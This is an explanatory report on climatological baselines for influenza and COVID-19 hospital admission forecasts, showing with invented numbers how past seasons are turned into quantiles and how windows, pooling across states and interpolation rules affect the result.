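# Climatological baselines for epidemic forecasts: how seasonal historical quantiles are built and how they compare with mechanistic models

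## What a climatological baseline is and what it is compared with

A climatological baseline is a forecast of disease incidence in a coming week based only on surveillance data from the same time of year in past seasons. Forecasters use it for diseases with a regular season, such as influenza, mostly as a standard of comparison for models that also account for the current outbreak. The name comes from meteorology, where a place's climatology is its usual weather for the time of year.

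In this example with invented numbers, a forecaster on January 14, 2026 wants to predict influenza hospital admissions in a mid-sized US state for the week of January 25 to 31. The forecaster looks up the state's weekly admissions for late January in earlier years, adds a few weeks on either side to have more values, and sorts them. Half of the values are below 250, one in twenty is below 40, and one in twenty is above 620. The forecast is therefore a median of 250, with a range from 40 to 620 that should contain the outcome nine times in ten.

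This procedure does not use the current level of influenza. If the state recorded 400 admissions in the week ending January 10, up from 320 the week before, the forecast for late January would still centre on 250, as it would if the latest count were 20.

A climatological baseline may have few past seasons to draw on. *FluSight 2025-2026* is the current round of an influenza forecasting project at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and its hospital admissions data begin with the 2020–21 season. A baseline for January 2026 therefore has only five earlier Januaries to use. In one of them, influenza was so scarce that CDC issued no forecasts, according to its page *About Flu Forecasting*.

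Incidence is the number of new cases, or in this report new hospital admissions, in a given period. US agencies count it by epidemiological week, which runs from Sunday to Saturday. Each week has a number, so forecasters can compare week 4 of one year with week 4 of another. The horizon is the number of weeks between the date of a forecast and the week being forecast.

A predictive quantile is the value that the outcome should fall below with a stated probability. In the example, 40 is the quantile at level 0.05 and 250 is the quantile at level 0.5, the median. A set of quantiles shows how unsure the forecaster is, which a single number cannot. *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (Lauer, Brown and Reich, 2020) gives the example of a forecast of 25 dengue cases in Singapore in a certain week, where 25 may be the most likely count but have only a 10% chance of being exactly right.

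### How a forecasting hub works

Most of the evidence on climatological baselines comes from forecasting hubs. A hub collects forecasts of the same quantities from many teams in one format, scores them, and usually combines them. CDC has run influenza forecasting challenges, now called FluSight, since 2013, and has supported a similar hub for COVID-19 since March 2020. The RSV Forecast Hub, which covers respiratory syncytial virus, has aligned its rules with these two, so all three take quantile forecasts of weekly hospital admissions over the same horizons.

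In FluSight the week turns on Wednesday. CDC releases admissions data for the week that ended the previous Saturday, and teams have until 11 p.m. Eastern time to submit. The Saturday after the deadline is the reference date, and horizons count from there:

end of target week = reference date + horizon × 7 days

In the example forecast, the reference date is January 17, so the week ending January 31 is at horizon 2. But that week is three weeks beyond the last observation, because the newest data stop at January 10. Hubs number their horizons differently. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier COVID-19 hub whose horizons ran from one to four weeks, whereas FluSight's run from zero to three.

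For each place and horizon, a team submits 23 quantiles, at levels 0.01 and 0.025, then 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, then 0.975 and 0.99. A complete submission covers the 50 states, Washington DC, Puerto Rico and the country as a whole at four horizons, which makes 4,876 numbers a week, but teams may leave out places or horizons. For COVID-19, CDC's *Behind the Model* explains that automatic checks confirm that each file covers the right dates and contains quantiles, and that CDC then builds an ensemble by taking the median of all the models' predictions. Ray and colleagues found that teams occasionally submitted wildly wrong forecasts because of software errors or odd input data, and such forecasts distort a median less than a mean. The COVID-19 hub switched from means to medians in July 2020.

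Hospitals and states correct their figures after first publishing them, so the figures a forecaster sees may differ from those used to score the forecast once the outcomes are known.

Because all the models use the same format, a baseline can be entered like any other model. *Recent scores* (2026), a report from the Delphi forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, lists CMU-climate_baseline among several dozen other influenza models.

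### The rival forecasts

The simplest rival is the last-value baseline, which carries the newest observation forward. In the example its median for late January is 400, because 400 is the latest count. What takes more care is the spread around that median. Ray and colleagues set out the version that the COVID-19 hub used, a random walk:

next week's count = this week's count + a random step

The method takes its steps from the place's own history. It pools every past change from one week to the next with a copy of each that has the sign reversed. If the past changes were +80, −30 and +10, the pool would contain ±80, ±30 and ±10. The reversed copies make the forecast symmetrical and keep its median at the latest count. The method adds another step for each further week ahead, so the range widens with the horizon, and it sets any negative quantile to zero. FluSight's official baseline is also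 of this type. It ignores the time of year, so the median stays at the latest count of 400 whether influenza is about to enter its usual rise or decline.

Statistical models forecast from patterns in data without representing how infection spreads. A simple one forecasts next week's count from the two latest counts, for instance by assuming that half of the latest change will happen again. If the counts were 320 and then 400, the forecast is 400 + 0.5 × 80 = 440. A forecaster would estimate the 0.5 from past data, and could add more weeks, other places or other sources such as wastewater measurements. CDC's COVID-19 hub receives both models this simple and models that use machine learning. Both baselines are also statistical models, since neither represents transmission, but they are named separately because they leave out information that other statistical models use.

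Mechanistic models do represent transmission, most often with compartments. The classic case is the SIR model, which divides a population of size N into susceptible (S), infectious (I) and recovered (R) people. Each day,

new infections = β × S × I / N

recoveries = γ × I

where β measures how readily people infect one another and γ is the share of infectious people who recover each day. Infections grow as long as β × S / N is larger than γ. If β is 1.5 times γ and everyone starts out susceptible, growth stops once the susceptible share falls below two thirds. The forecaster looks for values of β, γ and the starting conditions that reproduce the season so far, assumes that some fraction of infected people will need a hospital, and runs the equations forward. A peak can then appear in the forecast before there is any sign of one in the data. The price is a set of assumptions, among them, in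 the simplest version, that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else.

A renewal-equation model does without the compartments. It treats today's infections as the offspring of recent ones:

new infections = R × (weighted sum of past infections)

Here R is the reproduction number, the average number of people one case infects, and the weights reflect how long after infection people usually pass the disease on. Suppose that 60% of transmission happens in the first week and 40% in the second, that R is 1.2, and that admissions can stand in for infections. The forecast for the next week is then 1.2 × (0.6 × 400 + 0.4 × 320), or about 442. Most of the difficulty is in estimating R from recent data and then projecting it. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of January 14, 2026* (2026) lists Pyrenew, a model of this family contributed by a team at the agency's Center for Forecasting and Outbreak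 Analytics.

Lauer and colleagues describe a trade-off between mechanistic and statistical models. A mechanistic model, which is built on the biology of a disease, can handle new situations but often needs many parameters. A statistical model needs much less knowledge but assumes that incidence will follow past patterns. A climatological baseline makes the simplest version of that assumption.

In practice the categories overlap. The infectious disease group at Predictive Science, for example, uses an SIR model of influenza in which the reproduction number varies with school schedules and humidity. Both follow the calendar, so they bring much of the ordinary seasonality into a mechanistic model. The labels in hub reports are also rough. For CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*, staff sorted models by words in the teams' descriptions. "SEIR", "compartment" and "renewal" marked a model as mechanistic,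 while "regression" and "random walk" marked it as statistical. A model could carry several labels, and one without any mechanistic or machine-learning terms counted as statistical by default. Comparisons of "mechanistic models" with a baseline therefore describe a mixed group of models.

### Origins in weather forecasting

Meteorologists have long had both kinds of baseline. The Glossary of Meteorology defines a *climatological forecast* as one based only on a region's climatological statistics, ignoring what current conditions imply. It defines a *persistence forecast*, the counterpart of the last-value baseline, as a forecast that future weather will be the same as present weather.

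*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) made an early argument for taking climatology seriously. It proposed a score for probability forecasts that runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst possible ones, and applied it to ten forecasts of rain, three of which were followed by rain. A forecaster who could not tell one occasion from another would do best to state a 30% chance of rain every time, for a score of 0.42. Nobody knows the 30% in advance, so the forecaster would have to rely on past records. If those suggested 20%, the score would be 0.44. The actual forecasts scored 0.19. Brier concluded that a forecaster with no skill should state the climatological probabilities rather than always name the most common outcome.

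Forecasters later used this fallback as a reference point. WMO's Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research defines skill as accuracy relative to an unskilled forecast, such as chance, persistence or climatology. Epidemic forecasters then adopted both the idea and the vocabulary. The documentation of *Climatological forecaster*, a function in Delphi's epipredict software, likens its output to a "climate" forecast rather than a "weather" forecast, and describes the aim as predicting "typical January" behaviour from a long history of Januaries.

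### Origins in disease surveillance

Health departments had been summarising past seasons week by week for a different purpose, detecting outbreaks. One tool they use, common in Latin America, is the endemic channel. For each week or month of the year, staff calculate the median and the lower and upper quartiles of the counts from the past five to seven years. They plot these as three curves that divide a chart into zones, then add the current year's counts as they arrive. A count above the upper quartile falls in the epidemic zone. Bortman (1999), in *Elaboración de corredores o canales endémicos mediante planillas de cálculo*, showed how local health workers could make these charts with a spreadsheet.

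CDC's historical limits method serves a similar purpose for notifiable diseases in the United States. Stroup, Williamson and colleagues (1989) described it in *Detection of aberrations in the occurrence of notifiable diseases surveillance data*. The method compares the number of cases in the latest four weeks with 15 earlier totals, taken from the same four weeks, the four before and the four after in each of the past five years. A current total more than two standard deviations from the mean of those 15 is outside the historical limits. With a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, for example, a total of 150 would warrant a closer look, but 130 would not. Including the neighbouring periods triples the number of past values, and forecasters widen their windows for the same reason.

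An endemic channel is calculated in almost the same way as a climatological baseline, but people read the results differently. On an endemic channel chart, a count above the upper quartile is a warning. For a forecaster, such a count should occur one week in four, and a baseline whose upper quartile is hardly ever exceeded is too wide. The two uses also require different treatment of past epidemics. People trying to detect outbreaks have good reason to remove earlier epidemic years, which raise the threshold and can hide a new outbreak, but forecasters need those years because the upper quantiles will be too low without them.

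### What a baseline is for

A baseline is first of all a minimum standard. If an elaborate model cannot beat a rule that takes a few lines of code, there is little reason to rely on it. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis et al., 2024) reported that only six of 23 models beat the hub's last-value baseline in 2021–22, and 12 of 18 did in 2022–23. In 2023–24, the same kind of baseline did better than nine of the 28 models that CDC evaluated.

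A baseline also helps in judging the size of a model's error. An average error of 50 admissions may be excellent in a severe season and poor in a mild one, and dividing the model's error by a baseline's error on the same weeks partly adjusts for this. The resulting score depends on which baseline is used. Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, noted that meteorologists generally agree on using whichever naive method is more accurate. US influenza reports compare models with the last-value baseline. A model can beat that baseline and still do worse than a simple summary of past seasons, and the usual relative scores would not show this.

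Sometimes the baseline is itself a usable forecast. For example, the Climate Prediction Center, part of the US weather service, issues a "climatological outlook", marked CL, on its seasonal maps. A hospital manager who has to plan January staffing in September can use a baseline in much the same way. The latest influenza count is close to zero and is almost no help in predicting January, but past Januaries at least give a range to plan for. The manager cannot tell from them whether the coming January will be near the top or bottom of that range.

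## Turning past seasons into quantiles for a target week

The example forecast for late January depends on which past weeks the forecaster treats as the same time of year and how they turn those weeks' counts into quantiles. With so few seasons of influenza admissions data, both choices can change the outer quantiles substantially.

### Collecting the past values

In CDC's numbering of epidemiological weeks, week 1 ends on the first Saturday that falls on or after January 4. The target week in the example, January 25 to 31, 2026, is therefore week 4. In 2025, week 4 ran from January 19 to 25, so weeks with the same number can start up to six days apart in different years.

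For a target week w and a half-width k, the forecaster collects the counts from a window running from week w − k to week w + k of every past season. With k = 3, the seven-week window for week 4 runs from week 1 to week 7. *Forecasting Season 2024/25 Summary* (Shemetov and Weber, 2025) describes climate_base, a simple model for which the Delphi group chose a seven-week window. The group's epipredict software also uses three weeks on each side by default, according to its *climate_args_list* documentation page.

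The window has to wrap around near the New Year. For target week 2, three weeks earlier is "week −1", which means week 51 of the year before. The epipredict code in *R/step_climate.R* divides each week number by 52, keeps the remainder and turns 0 into 52, so −1, 0 and 1 become 51, 52 and 1. In climate_base, Delphi counts weeks by season instead of by calendar year, so late December and early January have consecutive numbers.

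Some years, most recently 2020 and 2025, have a week 53. A forecaster who treated it like any other week would have almost no history for it. The epipredict code takes it out of the usual numbering by labeling it 999, and adds its counts to every window that contains week 52 or week 1. With k = 3, those are the windows for weeks 49 to 52 and 1 to 4, which therefore hold eight weeks instead of seven in a season with a week 53.

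The label 999 causes an error when the forecast is made in week 53. The June 2025 version of *R/climatological_forecaster.R* adds the horizon to 999 and takes the remainder after dividing by 52, as it does for other weeks. At horizon 0 the remainder is 11, so the function returns a forecast for mid-March instead of the turn of the year. The function uses international week numbers by default, although the setting is called "epiweek". In that numbering, the next week 53 runs from December 28, 2026 to January 3, 2027, and anyone who runs this version unchanged on those dates will get the March forecast.

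The forecaster also has to leave out the current season. The epipredict function summarises all the history it is given, whatever the forecast date. In the example, the latest count of 400 would enter the window alongside the counts from past Januaries unless the user removed it. This mistake is more serious in a test on old data, because a user who sets an earlier forecast date but leaves the later data in place will build the forecast partly from the outcomes it is supposed to predict.

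### Quantiles from four seasons

The example forecast's median of 250 and 90% range from 40 to 620 are calculated from the invented admissions below. They cover four past seasons: one mild, one that peaked early and was declining by January, one moderate, and one severe with a late peak.

| Season | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 | Week 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 95 | 84 | 70 | 58 | 49 | 42 | 34 |
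| Early | 430 | 360 | 300 | 235 | 190 | 150 | 120 |
| Moderate | 310 | 290 | 275 | 260 | 240 | 225 | 205 |
| Severe | 380 | 450 | 530 | 610 | 650 | 600 | 520 |

Suppose the forecaster starts with week 4 alone. The sorted counts are 58, 235, 260 and 610. To get 23 quantiles from four numbers, the forecaster needs a rule for filling the gaps between them. R's standard function for this, *quantile*, offers nine. Hyndman and Fan compared them in 1996 and recommended the one R calls type 8, because its estimates are about as likely to be too high as too low whatever the shape of the distribution. The epipredict function uses this rule.

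Type 8 assigns the j-th smallest of n values to the level

(j − 1/3) / (n + 1/3)

and draws straight lines between those points. For four values the levels are 0.154, 0.385, 0.615 and 0.846. The median is halfway between 235 and 260, at 247.5. Level 0.25 is about 42% of the way from 0.154 to 0.385, so the lower quartile is 42% of the way from 58 to 235, or 132. The upper quartile comes to 464.

Below level 0.154, the sample has no smaller value to interpolate with, so the rule returns the minimum. The quantiles at 0.01, 0.025, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15 are all 58, and the five highest are all 610. Ten of the 23 quantiles in a hub submission would therefore equal the sample minimum or maximum, and the 90% range would be as wide as the 98% range.

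With all seven weeks there are 28 values. The smallest, 34, is now at level 0.024 and the next, 42, is at level 0.059. Level 0.05 is three quarters of the way between them, which gives 40. The same calculation for level 0.95, between the two largest values, 610 and 650, gives 620. The median is halfway between the 14th and 15th values, 240 and 260, so it is 250.

The climate_base method takes quantiles of the raw counts in a seven-week window, separately for each place. It assumes that any count from the window is as good a guess for the target week as any other, so a count from week 1 has the same weight as one from week 4.

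### The limit on extreme quantiles

Under type 8, the minimum of n values sits at level (2/3) / (n + 1/3), and every quantile below that level equals the minimum. The limit is about 0.15 for four values and 0.024 for 28. A forecaster needs at least 27 values to get a 0.025 quantile above the minimum, and 67 for the 0.01 quantile, the lowest that the hubs ask for. Getting 67 values would take 67 seasons with one week from each, or ten seasons with a seven-week window. Shemetov and Weber effectively had two seasons of admissions data for training, because they left out the first two as distorted by the pandemic. With a seven-week window, two seasons give 14 values and a limit of 0.047.

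Using another quantile rule changes the limit but adds no information. R's default, type 7, puts the smallest value at level 0 and the largest at level 1, so only the quantile at level 0 equals the minimum. But it also narrows the 90% range for the four week-4 counts from 58–610 to 85–558. Type 6 instead puts the smallest of n values at level 1/(n + 1), which is 0.2 for four values, so a forecaster would need 99 values to reach level 0.01.

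Type 6 corresponds to assuming that any order of the seasons' counts is equally likely. Under that assumption, the fifth of five seasons has a one-in-five chance of having the highest count and the same chance of having the lowest, so the range of the four past counts should contain the next one only 60% of the time. In a hub submission built from week 4 alone, that same range would appear as the 98% interval.

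No method of interpolating between four numbers can produce believable tails. To get them, a forecaster has to assume something about values that have not yet occurred or borrow values from elsewhere.

### Residuals around a moving centre

The epipredict function also uses neighbouring weeks, but differently from climate_base. It first calculates a centre for each week of the year by taking the median of the seven-week window around that week. The centre for week 4 is 250. If the weeks just outside the table have plausible counts, the centres for weeks 1 to 7 might be 282.5, 282.5, 282.5, 250, 230, 197.5 and 175.

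From each past count the function subtracts the centre of that count's own week. What remains is a residual. The severe season's 650 in week 5 becomes 650 − 230 = 420, and the mild season's 34 in week 7 becomes 34 − 175 = −141. The function collects the residuals from the seven weeks around the target, computes their quantiles with the type 8 rule, and adds them to the target week's centre:

forecast quantile at level p = centre of the target week + quantile of the residuals at level p

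In the example, the residuals have a 0.05 quantile of −202 and a 0.95 quantile of 407. Adding these to the centre, 250, gives a 90% range of 48 to 657. The median residual is 10, so the forecast distribution has a median of 260, although the function returns the centre as its point forecast. The residuals from weeks 1 and 7 depend on centres that have their own windows, so the forecast uses 13 weeks of each past season.

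This method lets the usual level rise and fall within the window but assumes that the scatter around it is constant. That is doubtful for epidemics, since counts usually vary more when they are high, so a residual from a busy week can be too large for a quiet one. If the centre in late autumn is 30 and the residual from a later week is −45, the forecast quantile is −15, which the function replaces with 0. Quantiles of raw counts never need this correction because they always lie between counts that hospitals have reported.

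Two of the function's settings also affect the result. The first, which is off by default, adds a copy of every residual with the opposite sign, as the last-value baseline does with its steps. Leaving it off suits influenza, because admissions cannot fall below zero but can rise to several times their usual level. The second controls which places' residuals are pooled. By default, the function pools residuals from all places, which according to *Climatological forecaster* is probably inappropriate when places differ in scale. The range of 48 to 657 uses only one state's residuals.

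### Kernel density estimates

CDC's early influenza challenges used a baseline that smoothed across values instead of across weeks. McGowan, Biggerstaff and colleagues (2019), in *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016*, call it the historical average forecast, although it is a full probability distribution. Teams in the 2015–2016 challenge forecast the percentage of outpatient visits that were for influenza-like illness, giving a probability for each half-point bin from 0 to 13% and for a last bin covering anything higher.

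For each week of the year, McGowan and colleagues used only that week's past values, from the 1997–98 season to 2014–15 without the 2009–10 pandemic season. That left at most 17 values for 27 bins. A simple tally would have put a probability of zero on many bins, and the challenge scored forecasts by the logarithm of the probability near the outcome, which is minus infinity at zero. (The organisers cut off scores at −10.)

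A kernel density estimate avoids empty bins by replacing each past value with a small bell curve centred on it and averaging the curves. For n past values x₁ to xₙ, the estimated probability that the outcome falls below q is

F(q) = (1/n) × the sum over all past values of Φ((q − xᵢ) / h)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and h, the bandwidth, is the standard deviation of each bell curve. The probability of a bin is F at its upper edge minus F at its lower edge. To get a quantile, the forecaster looks for the q at which F(q) equals the desired level.

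The method, applied to the four week-4 counts with a bandwidth of 100, gives a probability of about 3% to a count between 400 and 450, although no past season had a count in that range. The 0.95 quantile is 694, well above the highest count on record. The 0.05 quantile is −28 because the bell curve around the mild season's 58 extends below zero, so the forecaster has to set that quantile to 0.

| Method | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
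|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 4 alone, raw counts | 58 | 132 | 248 | 464 | 610 | 610 |
| Seven weeks, raw counts | 40 | 105 | 250 | 409 | 620 | 650 |
| Seven weeks, residuals | 48 | 145 | 260 | 377 | 657 | 670 |
| Week 4 alone, kernel (bandwidth 100) | 0 | 129 | 251 | 445 | 694 | 785 |

The medians differ by only 12 admissions, but the 0.99 quantiles differ by 175, mostly because of the bandwidth. Reducing the bandwidth from 100, an arbitrary choice for this example, to 50 would lower the kernel method's 0.95 quantile from 694 to 652. McGowan and colleagues use the Sheather–Jones method, which chooses a bandwidth from the data by estimating the curvature of the true distribution. This is reasonable with 17 values but unreliable with only four.

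Kandula, Pei and Shaman (2019) had a sample nearly that small in *Improved forecasts of influenza-associated hospitalization rates with Google Search Trends*, because few seasons of US hospitalization rates were available. They used the same kernel and bandwidth method for their baseline and built it for each season from all the others, including later ones. This gave more values for each week, but nobody could have issued those forecasts at the time.

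### What a wide window costs

A wider window adds values and also allows for differences in timing between influenza seasons. If the coming season runs two weeks ahead of a past one, the past season's count for week 6 may be a better guide to the coming season's week 4 than its count for week 4.

A window of three weeks on each side covers only modest shifts in timing, though. McGowan and colleagues report that national influenza activity peaked in week 52 of the 2014–15 season and in week 10 of the 2015–16 season. Delphi found that its climatological forecasts were a reasonable baseline in some cases but were not very effective when a season peaked at a much different time from the seasons in the training data.

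The cost is easiest to see where the season climbs steeply. Imagine that admissions double every two weeks in early winter and that every past season was identical, with these counts in the seven weeks around the target:

35, 50, 71, **100**, 141, 200, 283

The outcome for the target week is always 100, so a perfect baseline would have no spread. The quantiles of the raw counts have the right median, but they range from 35 to 283 entirely because of the season's slope. The window's mean is also too high, at 126. The residual method gives exactly 100, because each week's centre equals its own count and every residual is zero.

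A window of weeks centred on a peak gives a median that is too low. If the counts are 50, 70, 90, 100, 90, 70 and 50, the median is 70, which is 30% below the target week's true level. Using residuals does not correct the centre of the forecast, which is still the same median. The same problem arises with temperature sensors. *Probabilistic Models for Anomaly Detection in Remote Sensor Data Streams* (2012) used a moving average over neighbouring days and times to smooth daily averages that were too erratic with a few years of training data. A plain moving average would have been too low around the maximum and too high where the curve bends upward, so the paper proposed estimating the curve's local slope and removing it before averaging.

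When counts rise steeply in autumn, using raw counts from a seven-week window tends to make a climatological baseline's range too wide. In midwinter, when the usual level is flatter, the shortage of past seasons tends to make the range too narrow. Averaged over a whole year, these errors could partly cancel, so the baseline's coverage might look better than it is in any particular month.

A wide window also adds less information than the number of values suggests. Counts from neighbouring weeks of one season resemble each other, because a severe season is usually severe for weeks on end. For an average, a standard formula gives the number of independent values that would be equally informative:

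effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the total number of values, m is the number of weeks taken from each season, and ρ is the correlation between two weeks of the same season. With 28 values from four seasons and a correlation of 0.8, the effective number is 28 / 5.8, or 4.8. Taking seven weeks from each season instead of one therefore adds less than one extra season would. Widening the window to 13 weeks would raise the effective number only to 4.9 if the correlation stayed the same, while adding a fifth season with the seven-week window would raise it to 6.

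The formula does not apply exactly to quantiles, but the example shows the same effect. The seven lowest of the 28 counts all come from the mild season, so every forecast quantile below level 0.235 depends on that one winter. Without it, the 0.05 quantile would be 132 instead of 40. The 67 values needed for a 0.01 quantile are therefore only an arithmetic minimum. Ten seasons with seven weeks each would meet it, but an eleventh season would still have about a 9% chance of setting a new low for the target week.

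### Windows in weather climatologies

Meteorologists have much longer records, and they still use windows. *WeatherBench 2* (2023), a benchmark for global weather models, averages 30 years of data over a 61-day window around each day of the year, with weights that fall linearly from the middle of the window to zero at its edges. *Evaluation of 'Dunkelflaute' event detection methods considering grid operators' needs* (2024), which deals with periods of too little wind and sun for the power supply, uses 35 years of data and a nine-week window. That length was meant to smooth the curve while preserving the seasonal cycle.

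Both of these windows are wider than the seven weeks of climate_base, but they are used to estimate averages, where values from the two sides of a slope largely offset each other. They do not offset each other in a distribution's outer quantiles, because on a steep rise the highest values in a window come mostly from its later end and the lowest from its earlier end. The probabilistic climatology in *WeatherBench 2* uses no window and treats each of the 30 years as one possible outcome for the target day.

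*Forecast Evaluation*, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), describes how its AI Weather Quest forecasting competition builds a reference distribution for a given week. The competition takes five start dates, all within four days of the target date, from each of the past 20 years. This gives 100 values, although weeks that start two days apart share five of their seven days. For temperature, pressure and rainfall, the competition uses these values only to find the boundaries between fifths of the distribution, so the outermost quantiles are at levels 0.2 and 0.8. Influenza hubs ask for quantiles much further into the tails, and a climatological baseline has far fewer values from which to estimate them.

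ECMWF has used different windows for different purposes. It compares its forecasts with a "model climate", which it creates by running its forecasting model from the same calendar dates in past years. ECMWF's *Creation of M-Climate* describes an earlier version that used a five-week span (1,980 values) for shorter-range forecasts, where the priority was to capture the tails, and a one-week span (660 values) for longer-range forecasts, where the priority was the seasonal cycle. Before 2015 the model climate had only 500 values and was more prone to sampling error, according to *Creation of ER-M-Climate*. The newer longer-range version has 1,100 values, from 11 model runs for each of five start dates in each of 20 years (*Creation of SUBS-M-Climate*). Using 11 runs per start date gives ECMWF more values than the historical record alone could provide.

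Another approach is to summarise first and smooth afterwards. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026) calculates the mean and standard deviation of 30 past values for each place, day and time of day, then smooths both across the year with a weighted 31-day window. Each standard deviation is calculated from a single calendar day, so seasonal change from day to day cannot inflate it.

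An epidemic forecaster could do the same with quantiles, computing them separately for each week and then averaging them over neighbouring weeks. For the season in which counts double every two weeks, weights of 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1 would put every quantile at 116. That is somewhat above the true value of 100, but it would remove the false range from 35 to 283. The method would not improve the tail estimates, because with four seasons each week's extreme quantiles would still be that week's smallest and largest counts.

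*A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) builds a daily climatology of lightning in Australia from seven years of data, the weather record closest in length to an epidemic one. To reduce the noise from such a short record, the method smooths the probabilities with bell-shaped filters whose standard deviations are 15 days in time and 40 kilometres in space. About two thirds of the weight in time falls within 15 days of the target date.

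A window of a given width adds more information for most weather data than for influenza. A cold day in early January is a poor predictor of the temperature at the end of the month, so values from opposite ends of a window are nearly independent. In an influenza season, the same outbreak shapes the counts in all seven weeks of the window.

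## Which places and which years to include

A forecaster who needs more past values can widen the window, but neighbouring weeks of one season add little. The forecaster can also include other places or years, but their conditions may differ from those of the coming season in the state of interest.

### Pooling places

States differ in population, so a forecaster cannot mix their counts directly. Dividing each count by the state's population gives a rate per 100,000 people. The forecaster takes quantiles of the rates from all states and past seasons together, then converts them back into counts for each state:

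forecast count at level p = pooled rate at level p × population / 100,000

Suppose the state in the example has 5 million people. Its four past counts for week 4 (58, 235, 260 and 610) are then rates of 1.2, 4.7, 5.2 and 12.2 per 100,000. Suppose also that two other states had the same kinds of season at different levels, perhaps because their residents differ in age or their hospitals report differently.

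| State | Population | Mild | Early | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle (the example) | 5 million | 1.2 | 4.7 | 5.2 | 12.2 |
| Low-rate | 10 million | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| High-rate | 1 million | 2.5 | 9.0 | 11.0 | 24.0 |

The median of the 12 rates is 4.95, and the 90% range runs from the lowest, 0.5, to the highest, 24. Converted back into admissions, the forecasts are:

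| State | Own history: median (90% range) | Pooled: median (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Middle | 248 (58–610) | 248 (25–1,200) |
| Low-rate | 220 (50–550) | 495 (50–2,400) |
| High-rate | 100 (25–240) | 50 (5–240) |

The middle state keeps its median and gets a much wider range. The low-rate state gains some protection against a season far worse than any it has had, but its median is more than twice its usual level. The high-rate state does worst, because its median halves and its upper tail does not rise, since its own severe season was already the highest value in the pool. The pooled upper quartile for this state is 102 admissions, fewer than the 110 it had in its moderate season. In a pool of 50 states, its severe season would be one of 200 values and lie above the 0.99 quantile.

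Delphi's *season summary 2025* describes a model of this kind, climate_geo_agged, as having "effectively only one prediction", scaled to each place. For COVID-19 it did very badly in small states. Its worst average error in any state was 26 admissions per 100,000 people, compared with 2.4 for the other models. Pooling alone is unlikely to explain this gap. The model forecasts the same rate per head everywhere, so states with similar rates should have similar errors per head, whatever their size. A mistake in converting between counts and rates could have contributed.

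### Averaging local and pooled quantiles

A compromise is to use both sets of quantiles. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, give the recipe for CMU-climate_baseline, a model in the COVID-19 hub, as one of several model descriptions from which they had software rebuild the hub's models. CMU-climate_baseline uses data from 2022 onwards and a seven-week window. It calculates one set of quantiles from the state's own history and another from the pooled rates of all states, then takes a simple average at each level:

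forecast quantile at level p = (local quantile at p + pooled quantile at p) / 2

For the low-rate state, averaging gives a median of 358 and a 90% range from 50 to 1,475. That median is 63% above the state's own, compared with 125% for the pooled forecast. The high-rate state's median rises from 50 to 75, which is still a quarter too low. In both states, averaging halves the error that pooling introduces in the median.

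The width of any averaged interval is also the average of the two original widths. The low-rate state's local range is 500 admissions wide and its pooled range is 2,350 wide, so the averaged range is 1,425 wide. The averaged range does not get wider when the two forecasts disagree about the centre. If a local forecast had a 90% range of 80 to 120 and a pooled one had a range of 280 to 320, averaging their quantiles would give 180 to 220, which is very unlikely under both forecasts.

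The forecaster could instead average the probabilities, a method known as a linear pool. Half of the probability would then stay around 100 and half around 300, and the 90% range would run from a little above 80 to a little below 320. The choice may matter less in practice than this extreme case suggests. FluSight produced ensembles of both kinds in 2023–24, and *Flusion* (Ray, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that they performed very similarly, with slightly better calibration for the linear pool. But those ensembles combined many models that all used the latest data, and a state's own history and the national pool can differ much more than those models did.

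### Sharing the spread but not the level

A forecaster can also keep a separate centre for each state and pool only the residuals around it. The epipredict function does this by default. (A related function, *step_climate*, which supplies a seasonal average to other models, calculates a single national centre unless the user asks for one per state.)

With rates, this corrects the low-rate state's median but not its tails. The high-rate state's severe season was 14 per 100,000 above that state's median. Adding that difference to the low-rate state's median of 2.2 gives 16.2, or 1,620 admissions, almost three times the low-rate state's worst count. Relative variation also depends on population size. If counts varied only by chance, they would typically differ from the expected number by about 20% in a state with 25 expected admissions and by about 2% in one with 2,500. Ray and colleagues had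 a similar problem with Flusion, which went on to rank first in FluSight's 2023–24 season. In the first week, they included a component that shared residuals across places and data sources. They dropped it because its intervals seemed too wide, though they did not test this formally.

Dividing by each state's median instead of subtracting it works better in the example. The 12 rates become multiples of each state's usual level, and they fall into four tight groups:

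| Season | Multiples of the state's own median |
|---|---|
| Mild | 0.23, 0.23, 0.25 |
| Early | 0.90, 0.91, 0.95 |
| Moderate | 1.05, 1.09, 1.10 |
| Severe | 2.40, 2.46, 2.50 |

With the differences in level removed, pooling the three states adds much less information than it appears to, because they all went through the same four national seasons. The pool holds little more than four independent observations.

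The formula for the effective number of values also applies here, with states in place of weeks. Fifty states and four seasons give 200 values for one week of the year. If the correlation between two states in the same season is 0.6, the effective number is 200 / (1 + 49 × 0.6), or 6.6. Adding more states could not raise it above 4 / 0.6, or 6.7.

A bad national season pushes most states above their forecasts at the same time. If states were independent, the observed values would fall outside a well-calibrated 90% range in about five of 50 states each year. With a shared epidemic, this might happen in almost no states for several years and then in 40 states in one year. Coverage calculated over 50 states in one winter is therefore close to a single observation, however many forecasts it includes.

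Pooling data across places adds information about timing. In Delphi's summary, the first week of the 2024–25 season in which admissions reached half of their seasonal maximum ended on December 21 in the earliest places and February 8 in the latest. If a state has only a few seasons of its own and they all peaked around New Year, data from other states can show that a February peak is possible.

### Leaving out atypical years

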